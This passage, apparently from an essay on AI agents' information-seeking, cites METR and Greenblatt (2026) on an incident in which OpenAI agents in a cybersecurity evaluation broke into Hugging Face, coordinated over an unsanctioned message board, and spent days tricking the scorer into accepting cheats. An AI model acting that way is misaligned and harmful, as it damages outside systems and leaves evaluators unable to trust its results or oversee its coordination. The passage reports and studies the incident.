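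Information-seeking can also be part of harmful behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that they coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats. Tricking the scorer involves finding out what it will accept. The incident does not show that an exploration rule caused this behaviour, and agents can learn to seek information from ordinary rewards, as the experiments with varied training showed. METR wants independent investigations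 to examine, among other questions, whether particular training runs played a role, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.
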